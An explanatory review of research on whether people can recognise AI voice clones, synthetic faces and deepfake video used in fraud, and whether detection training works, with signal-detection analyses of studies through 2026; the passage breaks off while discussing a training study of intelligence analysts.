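# Can people be trained to detect AI impersonation? The evidence on detection, training and verification

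## What AI impersonation is and how detection is measured

AI impersonation is the use of deepfakes to pass as a particular real person or as a trustworthy stranger. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video that an AI system, known as the generator, has made or altered to look or sound authentic. Fraudsters posed as bank officials, relatives and company directors long before such systems existed, but they can now copy the real person's voice. In 2019 criminals imitated the voice of the chief executive of a UK energy company's parent firm, and the company transferred $243,000. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites that case alongside the robocalls that copied President Joe Biden's voice during the 2024 US primaries.

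Nobody knows how much of this kind of fraud there is. The FBI first counted AI-related scams separately in its report on 2025, which lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is roughly 2% of all complaints to the agency's internet crime centre that year and 4% of the losses, based on totals in SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). The category is too broad, because it includes forged documents as well as cloned voices. It probably also misses cases, because victims who never learn that a voice was synthetic have no reason to report the scam as AI-related.

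### What an impostor can produce

Sun and colleagues classify generated speech by its input. Text-to-speech systems read typed words aloud. Voice cloning systems read them in a particular person's voice, and some need only a few seconds of that person's recorded speech. Voice conversion takes speech and makes it sound like a different person, so an impostor can talk normally during a call while the listener hears someone else's voice. People commonly use "voice clone" for any synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person.

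A recorded message, unlike a live caller, cannot answer the target's questions, but it can still do damage. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) describes short clips in which a supposed relative in a crisis begs for money. In May 2025 the FBI warned of text and AI voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials. The senders built rapport, then offered to move the conversation to another platform and sent a link that gave them access to the target's accounts. The FBI first dated the campaign to April 2025. In a December update, it traced the activity back to at least 2023, according to Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns*.

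Impostors who use images often show a person who does not exist. Criminals use these AI-generated faces as profile photos in romance and investment fraud. Video impersonation copies a real person, usually through a face swap, which puts one person's face on another's moving head, or through lip-syncing, which fits the mouth to new words. Recorded clips can use either method, and live calls can be faked too. The FBI lists real-time video chats with supposed executives and police officers, and *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, warns that a phone app or free software can change a caller's face during the chat. Asking a doubtful online contact to turn the camera on is therefore no longer a fair test of whether the person is real.

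Detection research is also divided between copied people and invented ones. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies of fakes that imitate an existing person and excluded wholly synthetic faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested only wholly synthetic faces. Results for one kind of fake may not apply to the other. The remedies also differ, because people can phone the real person being imitated, but an invented investment adviser has no real counterpart to call.

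### Recognising, refusing and checking

Suppose an accounts clerk gets a video call from a fake finance director, who asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier. Researchers could record whether she can tell the director is fake, whether she pays, or whether she follows the firm's checking procedure. That procedure might be a callback, in which she ends the call and rings the director on the number in the staff directory.

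Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. If the fake fools the clerk but she calls back anyway, the money is safe. If she notices that the mouth moves oddly, she may still pay because the director is her boss and the deadline is in an hour. She may also refuse because the budget is spent, in which case a researcher can't infer from her refusal whether she can spot deepfakes.

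The experimental evidence for a gap between judging and acting comes from email. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, 2016) reports two experiments on phishing, in which fraudulent messages pose as legitimate ones. Participants performed differently when asked whether an email was phishing than when asked what they would do with it. They behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to recognise phishing still left them vulnerable. The gap can be reversed in telephone fraud. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people voiced suspicion of a scam call and then complied with it.

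Their own experiment shows why correctly telling a human voice from an AI voice may not protect people from fraud. They asked 22 people to sort 16 clips into human and AI voices. All 16 were openings of scam calls. An AI voice delivered eight of them, and hired speakers recorded the same scripts for the other eight. A listener who sorted every clip correctly would have labelled eight fraudulent calls "human". An AI voice doesn't prove fraud either, since many honest companies use synthetic voices for reminders and customer service.

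Studies of refusal are also limited because most cannot ethically take people's money. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls and asked whether they would comply. Overall compliance was 16.5%, and in scams involving a relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might do as the caller asked. These are intentions stated without pressure, and a frightened parent on a real call could behave differently. Still, the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, which better recognition of synthetic speech would not obviously change.

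### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Any test of telling real from fake can produce two kinds of error: missing a fake and calling a genuine item fake. Each has its own error rate.

- The **hit rate** (H) is the share of fakes that people correctly call fake.
- The **false alarm rate** (F) is the share of genuine items that people wrongly call fake.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, depends on H, F and the proportion of items that are fake. When half the items are fake, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F. If only one call in a thousand is fake, someone who always answers "real" is 99.9% accurate but detects none of the fakes.

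Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates skill from habit. It supposes that every item gives the listener some impression of fakeness, stronger on average for fakes than for genuine items, with a good deal of overlap. The listener says "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is the person's general leaning towards one answer, which depends on where the threshold sits. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then

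d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. Anyone whose hit rate equals their false alarm rate has a d′ of 0, however many fakes they catch. A common measure of response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for people who lean towards "fake" and positive for people who lean towards "real".

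A hypothetical example with two trainees, Ana and Ben, shows what the hit rate leaves out. They start with equal scores, take different courses, and then take a second test in which half the items are fake.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before training | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Ana, after training | 85% | 60% | 62.5% | 0.78 |
| Ben, after training | 85% | 30% | 77.5% | 1.56 |

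A course provider who tested Ana and Ben only on fakes would report the same improvement for both, from 60% to 85% detected. But only Ben has become better at telling fakes from genuine callers. Ana now says "fake" more often, so she also rejects most genuine callers. Her c has fallen from 0.14 to −0.64, while her d′ has not changed.

Participants in an experiment by Guo and colleagues showed the same pattern as Ana. After a general course on the flaws in synthetic faces, they caught more of the faces that GPT-5 had generated but also mistook more genuine photographs for fakes. Their accuracy on single images barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.7%. Warnings can have the same effect. Somoray and colleagues describe a study in which labels warning that a video might be a deepfake made viewers doubt authentic videos too. They urge researchers to report results for real and fake items separately.

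A shift in response bias can still be useful. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, compared the costs and benefits of measures against phishing and found that changing response bias had a greater net benefit than raising sensitivity. That is plausible for email, where a false alarm may only delay a reply. A false alarm on the phone is more serious if it means hanging up on a daughter who really has had an accident. Whether Ana's new suspicion is useful depends on how she acts on it, and ringing back is better than ignoring the call.

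### When fakes are rare

Laboratory tests usually contain many fakes, and participants usually know that some are coming. Outside the laboratory, fakes are less common and people usually don't know to expect them. In one study that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, researchers showed people a manipulated video and asked them to guess what the study was about, and none of them mentioned manipulation.

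The share of all calls, messages or images that are fake is the base rate, and it decides how far anyone can trust an alarm. Writing b for the base rate, the share of alarms that are right is

bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Suppose a firm receives 100,000 calls, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake. Its staff have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which would make them strong performers in a laboratory. They catch 80 of the 100 fakes but also flag 19,980 of the 99,900 genuine calls, so about 0.4% of their alarms are right. If excellent training lifts them to 90% hits and 10% false alarms, they catch 90 fakes and wrongly flag 9,990 genuine calls, so about 0.9% of their alarms are right. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, 80% of their alarms would be right before the training and 90% after it.

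At this base rate, staff with a 90% hit rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one genuine call in 1,100, for half of their alarms to be correct. That requires a d′ of roughly 4.4, compared with 2.6 for the well-trained staff in the example. People who find that their suspicions are wrong more than 99 times in 100 will probably stop acting on them.

However, the base rate of fraud must be far higher among calls that ask for an urgent payment to an unfamiliar account than among calls in general. If 1 in 10 of those calls were fraudulent, again an invented figure, the untrained staff would be right in 31% of their alarms. A rule based on the request ("any change of bank details needs a callback") takes advantage of this higher base rate and works without anyone judging the voice.

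### Kinds of training and what a trial needs

The simplest training is a list of flaws, or artefacts, that generators tend to leave, such as overly smooth skin or mismatched earrings. Trainers can also show people labelled examples and give them feedback after each guess. Employers send simulated attacks, mostly phishing emails, and teach the employees who fall for them. Finally, people can practise a procedure, such as ending a call and ringing back.

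Lists of warning signs and labelled examples help only when a fake has flaws, while practice at calling back doesn't depend on them. Official advice often mixes the two approaches without distinguishing them. In 2024, the FBI advised people to look for distorted hands and unrealistic teeth, and also to hang up and call the organisation directly. In May 2025, it advised listening closely to tone and word choice but acknowledged that a clone and the real person "can sound nearly identical", which is a reason to call back first.

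Researchers need an untrained control group to find out whether a course works, because people may improve just by taking a similar test twice. Somoray and colleagues found that six of the experiments in their review had no control group or condition and that only two measured performance both before and after training. Guo and colleagues gave each of their 524 participants one of two courses, so their trial can show which course helped more, but some of the improvement after either one could come from practice with the test.

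The test must include genuine items, because Ana would pass without them. It should also include fakes from generators that the course did not cover, since flaws differ between systems. Guo and colleagues found tiny oval and diamond-shaped textures in the skin of faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator, but no abnormal skin patterns in the GPT-5 faces they sampled. Learning to zoom in on skin texture therefore gives a trainee little help with GPT-5 faces. Their tests used new pictures from generators that the training had covered, which is less demanding than testing with pictures from a new generator.

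How long training lasts also matters, because employers train staff about once a year and a fraudulent call can come in any month. None of the experiments in Somoray and colleagues' review, whose search ended in December 2023, retested people later. Guo and colleagues retested people after five months, on both the earlier images and new ones. Of the original 524 people, 342 returned, and they may have been the ones who had paid the most attention the first time.

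## How well untrained people recognise cloned voices and synthetic video

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study of how well people tell synthetic speech from real recordings, used an online game. Players heard one clip at a time, replayed it as often as they liked, answered "real" or "fake", and then saw the right answer. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on genuine recordings and on fakes from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Müller had used the same game in a 2021 study, with 472 players and fakes from 13 systems, so the results can be compared over time.

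### Trust and sensitivity since 2021

Players correctly identified 72.9% of fake recordings in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026. Their accuracy on genuine speech fell much further, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. They call this a "skepticism shift".

The figures support only part of that conclusion. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of real speech that players wrongly rejected rose from 27.3% to 35.9%, but the share of fakes they caught fell from 72.9% to 71.2%. If players had become more suspicious but were still as good at telling fakes from real speech, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in 2026. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures that ability, fell by about a quarter, from 1.21 to 0.92.

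Trust also fell, with response bias (c) moving from almost exactly 0 to −0.10, a small lean towards "fake". Players with a d′ of 0.92 and no bias would have scored about 68% on both genuine and fake clips. By that estimate, lower sensitivity accounts for about five of the 8.6 percentage points lost on genuine speech, and suspicion accounts for the rest.

The most likely reason for the lower sensitivity is that the fakes improved. In 2026 players caught 75.4% of the fakes from one older family of text-to-speech systems, 65.9% of those from systems built like large language models, and 61.3% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. Players' d′ for the commercial fakes, measured against the same genuine clips, was about 0.65, roughly half the 2021 figure. Fraudsters can choose which generator they use, so 61.3% is probably a better guide to how often people would detect a fraudster's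 fake than the 71.2% average, which includes many systems that few criminals would pick.

The comparison between the two years is rough, though. The clips were different, the players chose to take part and were mostly young, and some may have played both times. The game also used a system's fakes less often the more easily players caught them. It did this in 2021 too, but the later version had 138 systems and so far more hard fakes to choose from.

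Players may also have heard more fakes than genuine clips. The design specified equal numbers, but the overall accuracy of 68.7% is closer to the score on fakes than to the score on genuine speech, which implies that about 65% of the judgments concerned fakes. Players saw the right answer after every clip, so they could have noticed such an imbalance and begun to favour "fake". A slight shift towards that answer would be enough to produce a c of −0.10.

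People judge a genuine voice partly by comparison with the other voices in the test, which is another reason to doubt that the public's attitude has changed. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human voices to two groups of 50 British listeners on the same day. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which copy nobody in particular, and called 81% of the human voices human. The other group heard them mixed with clones of the same speakers and called 62% of the human voices human. The 19-point gap came entirely from changing the fakes, and it is more than twice the drop in Müller and Choong's game.

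### Clones, generic voices and the cues people use

In those experiments, listeners found clones much harder to identify than generic AI voices. They called 41% of the generic voices human, and Lavan and colleagues report an average d′ of 1.30 for telling them from real ones. They called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, and the d′ of 0.10 was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When a third group heard all three kinds together, they called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. The clones came from a cheap consumer service in October 2024 and needed about four minutes of recorded speech each, so they aren't the best a fraudster can produce now.

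Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same company's cloning service, but their listeners did better. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans and asked 300 people to label single clips as real or cloned. Half the clips were real, and the average length was about five seconds. Listeners correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, for a d′ of about 0.73. That is well above 0.10 but still weak, and a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

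The difference probably comes from how the researchers prepared the recordings. Lavan and colleagues had every speaker read a sentence aloud, removed breaths and background noise from both the human and fake recordings, and left out recordings with stutters or obvious reading mistakes. Barrington and colleagues kept more of these noises and speech errors, and some of their speakers were answering open questions. Every listener correctly classified the same six clips. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah".

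A small follow-up with 30 new listeners suggested the same thing. Median accuracy was 56.7% on clips of people reading, 76.7% on unscripted speech and 83.3% on clips that combined the two. But unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and when Barrington and colleagues included both clip length and whether the speech was scripted in one statistical model, neither had a significant effect by itself.

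So the untidiness of real speech may help listeners more than flaws in the fake do, and fraudsters can imitate that untidiness. Bhatti and colleagues wrote "um", "uh" and small repetitions into all their scam scripts, so the AI voices hesitated in the same places as the human speakers. Listeners often gave those hesitations as their reason for answering "human", which was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips. For five of the eight human recordings, more listeners answered "AI" than "human", and listeners complained that the speakers sounded monotonous or too polished.

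Accuracy in that experiment was 37.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but much of the shortfall comes from the scoring. Bhatti and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so a listener who was unsure about a quarter of the clips and guessed at the rest would score 37.5% on average. They report a d′ of about 0, which fits this explanation. The study had only 22 listeners, two AI voices and two human speakers, so it is too small to show how often people would recognise an AI voice in scam calls generally. The AI voices were also generic, a kind that Lavan and colleagues' listeners could often identify.

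Other popular cues are no more reliable. In Barrington and colleagues' two experiments, listeners mentioned background noise 79 times, but the amount of noise in a clip had no significant effect on their accuracy. The worst performers relied more on breathing than the best did, while the best paid more attention to the pace of speech. Participants in another experiment disagreed about what a husky voice meant. Some said the words themselves sounded AI-generated, although the real and fake versions had identical wording.

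*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distraction makes cloned voices harder to detect. Thirty people aged 20 to 36 heard a short sample of each of four newsreaders' real voices, then judged whether clips were real or cloned. They were right 68% of the time when they only had to listen. When they also had to watch digits on a screen and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1, they were right 66% of the time, not a significant difference. When news footage played alongside the voice, their accuracy was significantly higher, at 75%.

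This doesn't show that distraction is harmless during a phone call. The footage test came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and it had only eight clips per person. The digit task was also undemanding. Of the 30 participants, 19 found judging voices no harder with it, including six who found it easier. A call from a supposed daughter in tears would distract a parent in a quite different way.

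| Test | Correct on real voices | Correct on AI voices | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 players | 72.7% | 72.9% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 players, all systems | 64.1% | 71.2% | 0.92 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 players, commercial systems | 64.1% | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, clones, sound only | 70% | 63% | 0.86 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67.4% | 60.8% | 0.73 |
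| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices | 81% | 59% | 1.11 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 42% | 0.10 |

The d′ values in the table are calculated from the two averages in each row. They can differ from the average of individual listeners' scores, which is why the generic voices have a d′ of 1.11 here and 1.30 in Lavan and colleagues' analysis.

In the experiments by Gohsen et al., Barrington et al. and Lavan et al., people identified real voices more accurately than AI ones, which means they leaned towards answering "real". Only the 2026 players leaned towards "fake". Because they had come to a website to spot fakes, their results are weak evidence that people in general have lost trust in recorded speech.

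People are also poor at judging whether their answers are right. Nearly half of Bhatti and colleagues' listeners were "very confident" about at least five of the 16 clips, and many confident answers were wrong. Gohsen and colleagues found that confident answers were right more often, but the correlation was very weak, at 0.06 when people only listened and 0.17 when they had the digits to watch.

### Recognising a particular person

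A parent who gets a call from a daughter in trouble may doubt that the caller is really her, but is unlikely to wonder whether the voice is synthetic. These are separate questions, since a clone may sound perfectly human but not much like the person it copies.

Barrington and colleagues tested this with a separate group of 304 listeners, who heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be AI-generated. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical (median) listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, the typical listener said "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

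Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a much larger collection of such judgments. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 American public figures with other recordings, clones and blends of two voices. They judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be the same person in 59% of responses, only ten percentage points below the 69% for two real recordings of one speaker.

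The two studies' results differ even for real voices, probably because the recordings came from different sources. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded themselves through one web application, while Tang and Groh took clips from interviews and podcasts, where a speaker's manner and microphone vary between recordings. Listeners who don't know a voice tend to mistake that variation for a change of speaker. Tang and Groh's averages also depend heavily on ten people, who supplied 30% of the judgments.

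If people treated "this doesn't sound like the same person" as a warning sign, they would flag 41% of clones and 31% of genuine recordings, based on Tang and Groh's figures. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.27, much worse than listeners manage when researchers ask them directly whether a voice is AI-generated.

The same data suggest how much cloning adds to ordinary impersonation. When the second recording came from another person of the same gender, age bracket and accent group, listeners thought it was the same speaker 26% of the time. When it was a clone, they thought so more than twice as often. The clones varied widely in quality, and for 26% of them most listeners said "different". But a fraudster who can make several recordings can send the best one.

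But most of these listeners didn't know the voices. In 78% of the judgments in Tang and Groh's study, the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four. People recognise familiar voices from long-term memory, and they are better at this than at matching recordings of strangers, so a mother might notice a poor clone of her son that would fool a stranger. But she might also excuse the differences if the caller says he has just been in a car crash and is using a borrowed phone.

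Some direct evidence suggests that people often fail to recognise clones of familiar voices. Gohsen and colleagues describe a study in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a professor's voice that the participants knew. Participants correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases, though 50% isn't the right benchmark for that score because they could also give intermediate answers or say that they had no idea.

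### Faces and video

Researchers have tested pictures and video more often than voices. The meta-analysis *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) statistically pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
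| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

An early version of the paper, titled *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level". Here "at chance" means that the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, includes 50%. This doesn't show that people were guessing. The audio results are compatible with an average of 40%, which would be alarming, and with one of 80%, which would be quite good. The abstract of the published version states more carefully that detection was not significantly above chance.

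It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Diel and colleagues call them "detection rates (sensitivity)" in the published abstract, and outside signal detection theory "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate. If it does here, guessing would not necessarily produce a score of 50%, because the hit rate also depends on response bias, the general tendency to favour one answer over the other. Diel and colleagues also pooled the results as odds ratios and got a detection figure of 39%, significantly below chance. A general tendency to answer "real" could produce a figure that low.

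In a newer analysis focused on still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, significantly above chance. This is compatible with the result from Diel and colleagues, who put accuracy for images at chance, because 56.1% falls well within their interval for images.

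Even if the 56.1% is exactly right, accuracy that low has little practical value. Guessing would get 50 of 100 faces right, and the average participant got about 56. For someone with no bias towards answering "real" or "fake", that is a d′ of about 0.3. Stockner and colleagues also found that people were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones, and that results varied widely between experiments. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a test in which about 2,200 people rated 200 faces on a scale from fake to real and performed at chance.

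People generally do somewhat better with video than with audio, but the video studies tested very different tasks. Barrington and colleagues contrast studies of people talking to the camera, where viewers were barely better than chance, with a large experiment on political speeches, where viewers were right at least 80% of the time. Viewers of the speeches knew the politicians, how they usually talk and what they were likely to say. They did worse when they heard only the sound. An employee may have similar knowledge of a finance director, but not of a bank's fraud investigator or an investment adviser met online.

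Somoray and colleagues found the same spread in their review. Accuracy depended on the quality of the deepfake and on how familiar viewers were with the person in it, and the studies used such different measures that their results were hard to compare. A single average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well someone would do on a particular call. People on a video call also have both a voice and a face to judge, and the averages for voices and still pictures don't show how they would weigh the two together.

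### People who are not expecting a fake

Nearly all of these participants knew they were looking or listening for fakes. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, compared people who knew with people who didn't. They showed about 1,080 UK residents a genuine interview clip of the actor Tom Cruise, to make sure everyone knew his face and voice, and then five short videos of him. One group saw only real videos. For the other two groups, the fourth video was a deepfake by a visual effects artist.

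Of the people who saw the deepfake without any warning, 32.9% said afterwards that they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real videos. The video that the deepfake group most often picked out as odd was a genuine one. Participants who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something strange, but they were about as likely to do so when all five videos were real, so knowing about deepfakes had made them more suspicious but not clearly better at detecting them.

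The third group learned in advance what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five videos was fake. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and no other video, close to the 20% expected from picking one video at random. The scoring was strict, though, and counted anyone who also chose a real video as wrong. Forty-five per cent of the group chose more than one video. Among people who chose just one, 39.3% were right, about twice the rate expected by chance. The warning may well have helped some viewers while also leading to false alarms about real videos.

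Lewis and colleagues also calculated that someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time has only an 11.6% chance of getting all five right. An employee who has to judge every caller for a year has many more chances to make a mistake.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It used one deepfake of one celebrity, made by a professional before the end of 2023, and viewers of a harmless clip have no particular reason to look for anything strange. The target of a fraud gets a reason when the caller asks for money or a password, but by then the voice or face may already have convinced them.

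In a more recent voice experiment, Barrington and colleagues' listeners also did not know that any of the voices were synthetic, and they mostly accepted a clone as the same person. In another, Lavan and colleagues had their first two groups rate how trustworthy every voice sounded before revealing that some were AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 100, clones averaged 58.9 and real voices 57.1, a difference that was not significant. Generic AI voices scored significantly higher than real voices, at 57.9 compared with 53.8.

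The result for generic voices is more worrying for fraud. Listeners found these voices slightly more trustworthy than those of real people, although they could often tell whether the voices were human or AI when the researchers later asked. An impostor posing as a stranger, such as a bank employee, may therefore not need an especially realistic voice.

None of these experiments put participants on a live phone or video call, so they can't show how many finance workers would have recognised the fake chief financial officer in the $25 million video-call fraud that both Barrington and colleagues and Müller and Choong cite. A live call could be easier or harder to judge than a recording. An impostor speaking in real time can't go back and fix mistakes, whereas Lavan and colleagues regenerated clips with audible flaws and Gohsen and colleagues edited theirs by hand. But the target of a live call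 has to follow the conversation, answer questions and cope with pressure, often over a poor connection that hides flaws or provides an excuse for them.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking and asking open-ended questions, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech. The advice is reasonable but untested. In their experiment, a text-to-speech system read out transcripts of what people had said spontaneously, and listeners may have recognised it by its delivery. If a fraudster used voice conversion instead, the pauses, stumbles and changes of pace would come from a real person.

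## Training people to recognise synthetic faces and video

Most courses on synthetic faces teach people to check each picture against a list of flaws. A few recent courses ask people to judge the face as a whole, by how symmetrical, attractive or memorable it is. Researchers have tested both methods, though nearly always on still pictures.

Many of the trials used portraits from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, which Nvidia released in 2020 and 2021. Both are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one neural network generates faces and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer distinguish its faces from real photographs. The people in the portraits don't exist, so these trials mainly concern fake profile photos.

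### Teaching a list of flaws

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a course that takes about five minutes. Of their 664 participants, 381 had typical face-recognition skills and 283 were super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces.

Trainees looked at six StyleGAN3 faces, one at a time, each with a caption pointing out what was wrong with it, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten practice faces, finding out after each one whether they were right, and looked at the six flawed faces again. In the test, they had up to ten seconds to decide whether each new face was real.

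Untrained typical viewers caught 31% of the fakes, and trained ones caught 51%. But the trained group still couldn't tell real faces from fake ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Gray and colleagues' averages for d′ and response bias imply that trained viewers also called about 51% of the real faces fake, up from about 46% among untrained viewers.

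The course still had an effect, because untrained viewers had done worse than guessing. Their d′ was −0.49, meaning they accepted generated faces as real more often than they accepted real ones. A second experiment showed people a real and a generated face side by side and asked which was not real. A tendency to answer "fake" can't help in that test, because one of the two faces is always fake. Untrained typical viewers chose correctly 42% of the time and trained ones 48%, so flaw training again brought them roughly up to chance.

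The training was more useful for super-recognisers. In the single-face test, the share of fakes they caught rose from 41% to 64%, while their false alarm rate apparently stayed at about 37%. Their d′ rose from 0.02 to 0.74. But they had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three face tests, and only about one person in 40 scores that high on any one of them. An employer can't expect ordinary accounts staff to do as well.

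Some of the improvement may come from looking longer. Typical viewers took a median of about 1.6 seconds per face without training and 3.0 seconds with it. Gray and colleagues recruited separate samples for the trained and untrained tests instead of assigning people at random, and did not retest anyone later.

They acknowledge that the method depends on the pictures having flaws, and describe two earlier experiments that illustrate the problem. In both, researchers trained people to spot passport photos that blend two faces into one. The training worked when the blended photos had blurred hair and jawlines, but failed when the researchers cleaned up the blurs and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

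### Which kind of lesson works

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in a trial presented at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They randomly assigned 1,200 US adults to one of the lessons or to no training:

- **Written tips** described five kinds of flaw: misshapen bodies, an overly polished look, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural sense.
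- **Tips with example images** used the same wording but showed each flaw in a picture.
- **A game** gave people 30 seconds to click on the flaw in each example and awarded points.
- **Practice with feedback** had people judge ten images and told them whether they were right, without any tips.
- **An explanation** described in a paragraph how AI systems learn to generate images.

Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. The images included portraits and everyday scenes, and the fakes came from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney or had already spread widely online. Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 600 new people, registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

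| Lesson | Fakes correct, first trial | Real images correct, first trial | Fakes correct, repeat | Real images correct, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
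| Explanation | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

Tips with example images worked best. In the first trial, people given them caught 13 percentage points more of the fakes than the untrained group, but correctly identified four points fewer of the real images. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, their overall accuracy would have been only 4.5 points higher. Their d′, calculated from the averages in the table, was 1.49, compared with 1.28 for the untrained group. The repeat trial gave a better result, with a d′ of 1.84 compared with 1.45 and almost no loss of accuracy on real images.

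The game was much less useful in the repeat. Players caught nine percentage points more fakes than untrained people, a statistically significant improvement, but they also rejected more real images. Their d′ was 1.43, practically the same as the untrained group's 1.45, so they had only become more suspicious, like Ana in the earlier example.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improve detection "while maintaining trust in real images", but their evidence that trust was maintained is weak. They set out to show that any change in accuracy on real images was smaller than five points, and none of the lessons met that standard in the first trial. For tips with example images, the plausible change in accuracy ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

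Two weeks later, people judged the set of 15 images they hadn't yet seen. In the first trial, those who had studied the tips with examples caught 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% for the untrained group, a difference that was no longer significant. In the repeat trial, the difference was still significant, at 77.5% compared with 68.9%, although the trained group was also three percentage points worse on real images. Some of the benefit probably lasts two weeks, but the advantage on fakes had shrunk in both trials, and about a third of the people in the first did not return.

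Geissler and colleagues also asked people whether they would share each image on social media. In the first trial, untrained people said they would share 15% of the fakes they had correctly identified, compared with 6% for people who had seen the tips with examples. The repeat trial found no significant reduction.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy on real images rose after flaw training. It should fall if such training mostly makes people suspicious. In 2024 they trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes going through 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, explaining the same five kinds of flaw that Geissler and colleagues taught. The analysts judged 40 images before the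 session and 40 different ones afterwards, with no time limit per image. The fakes came from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

Kamali and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They report a 14.2-point rise in accuracy on real images and a 4-point rise on AI-generated images, which was not significant.

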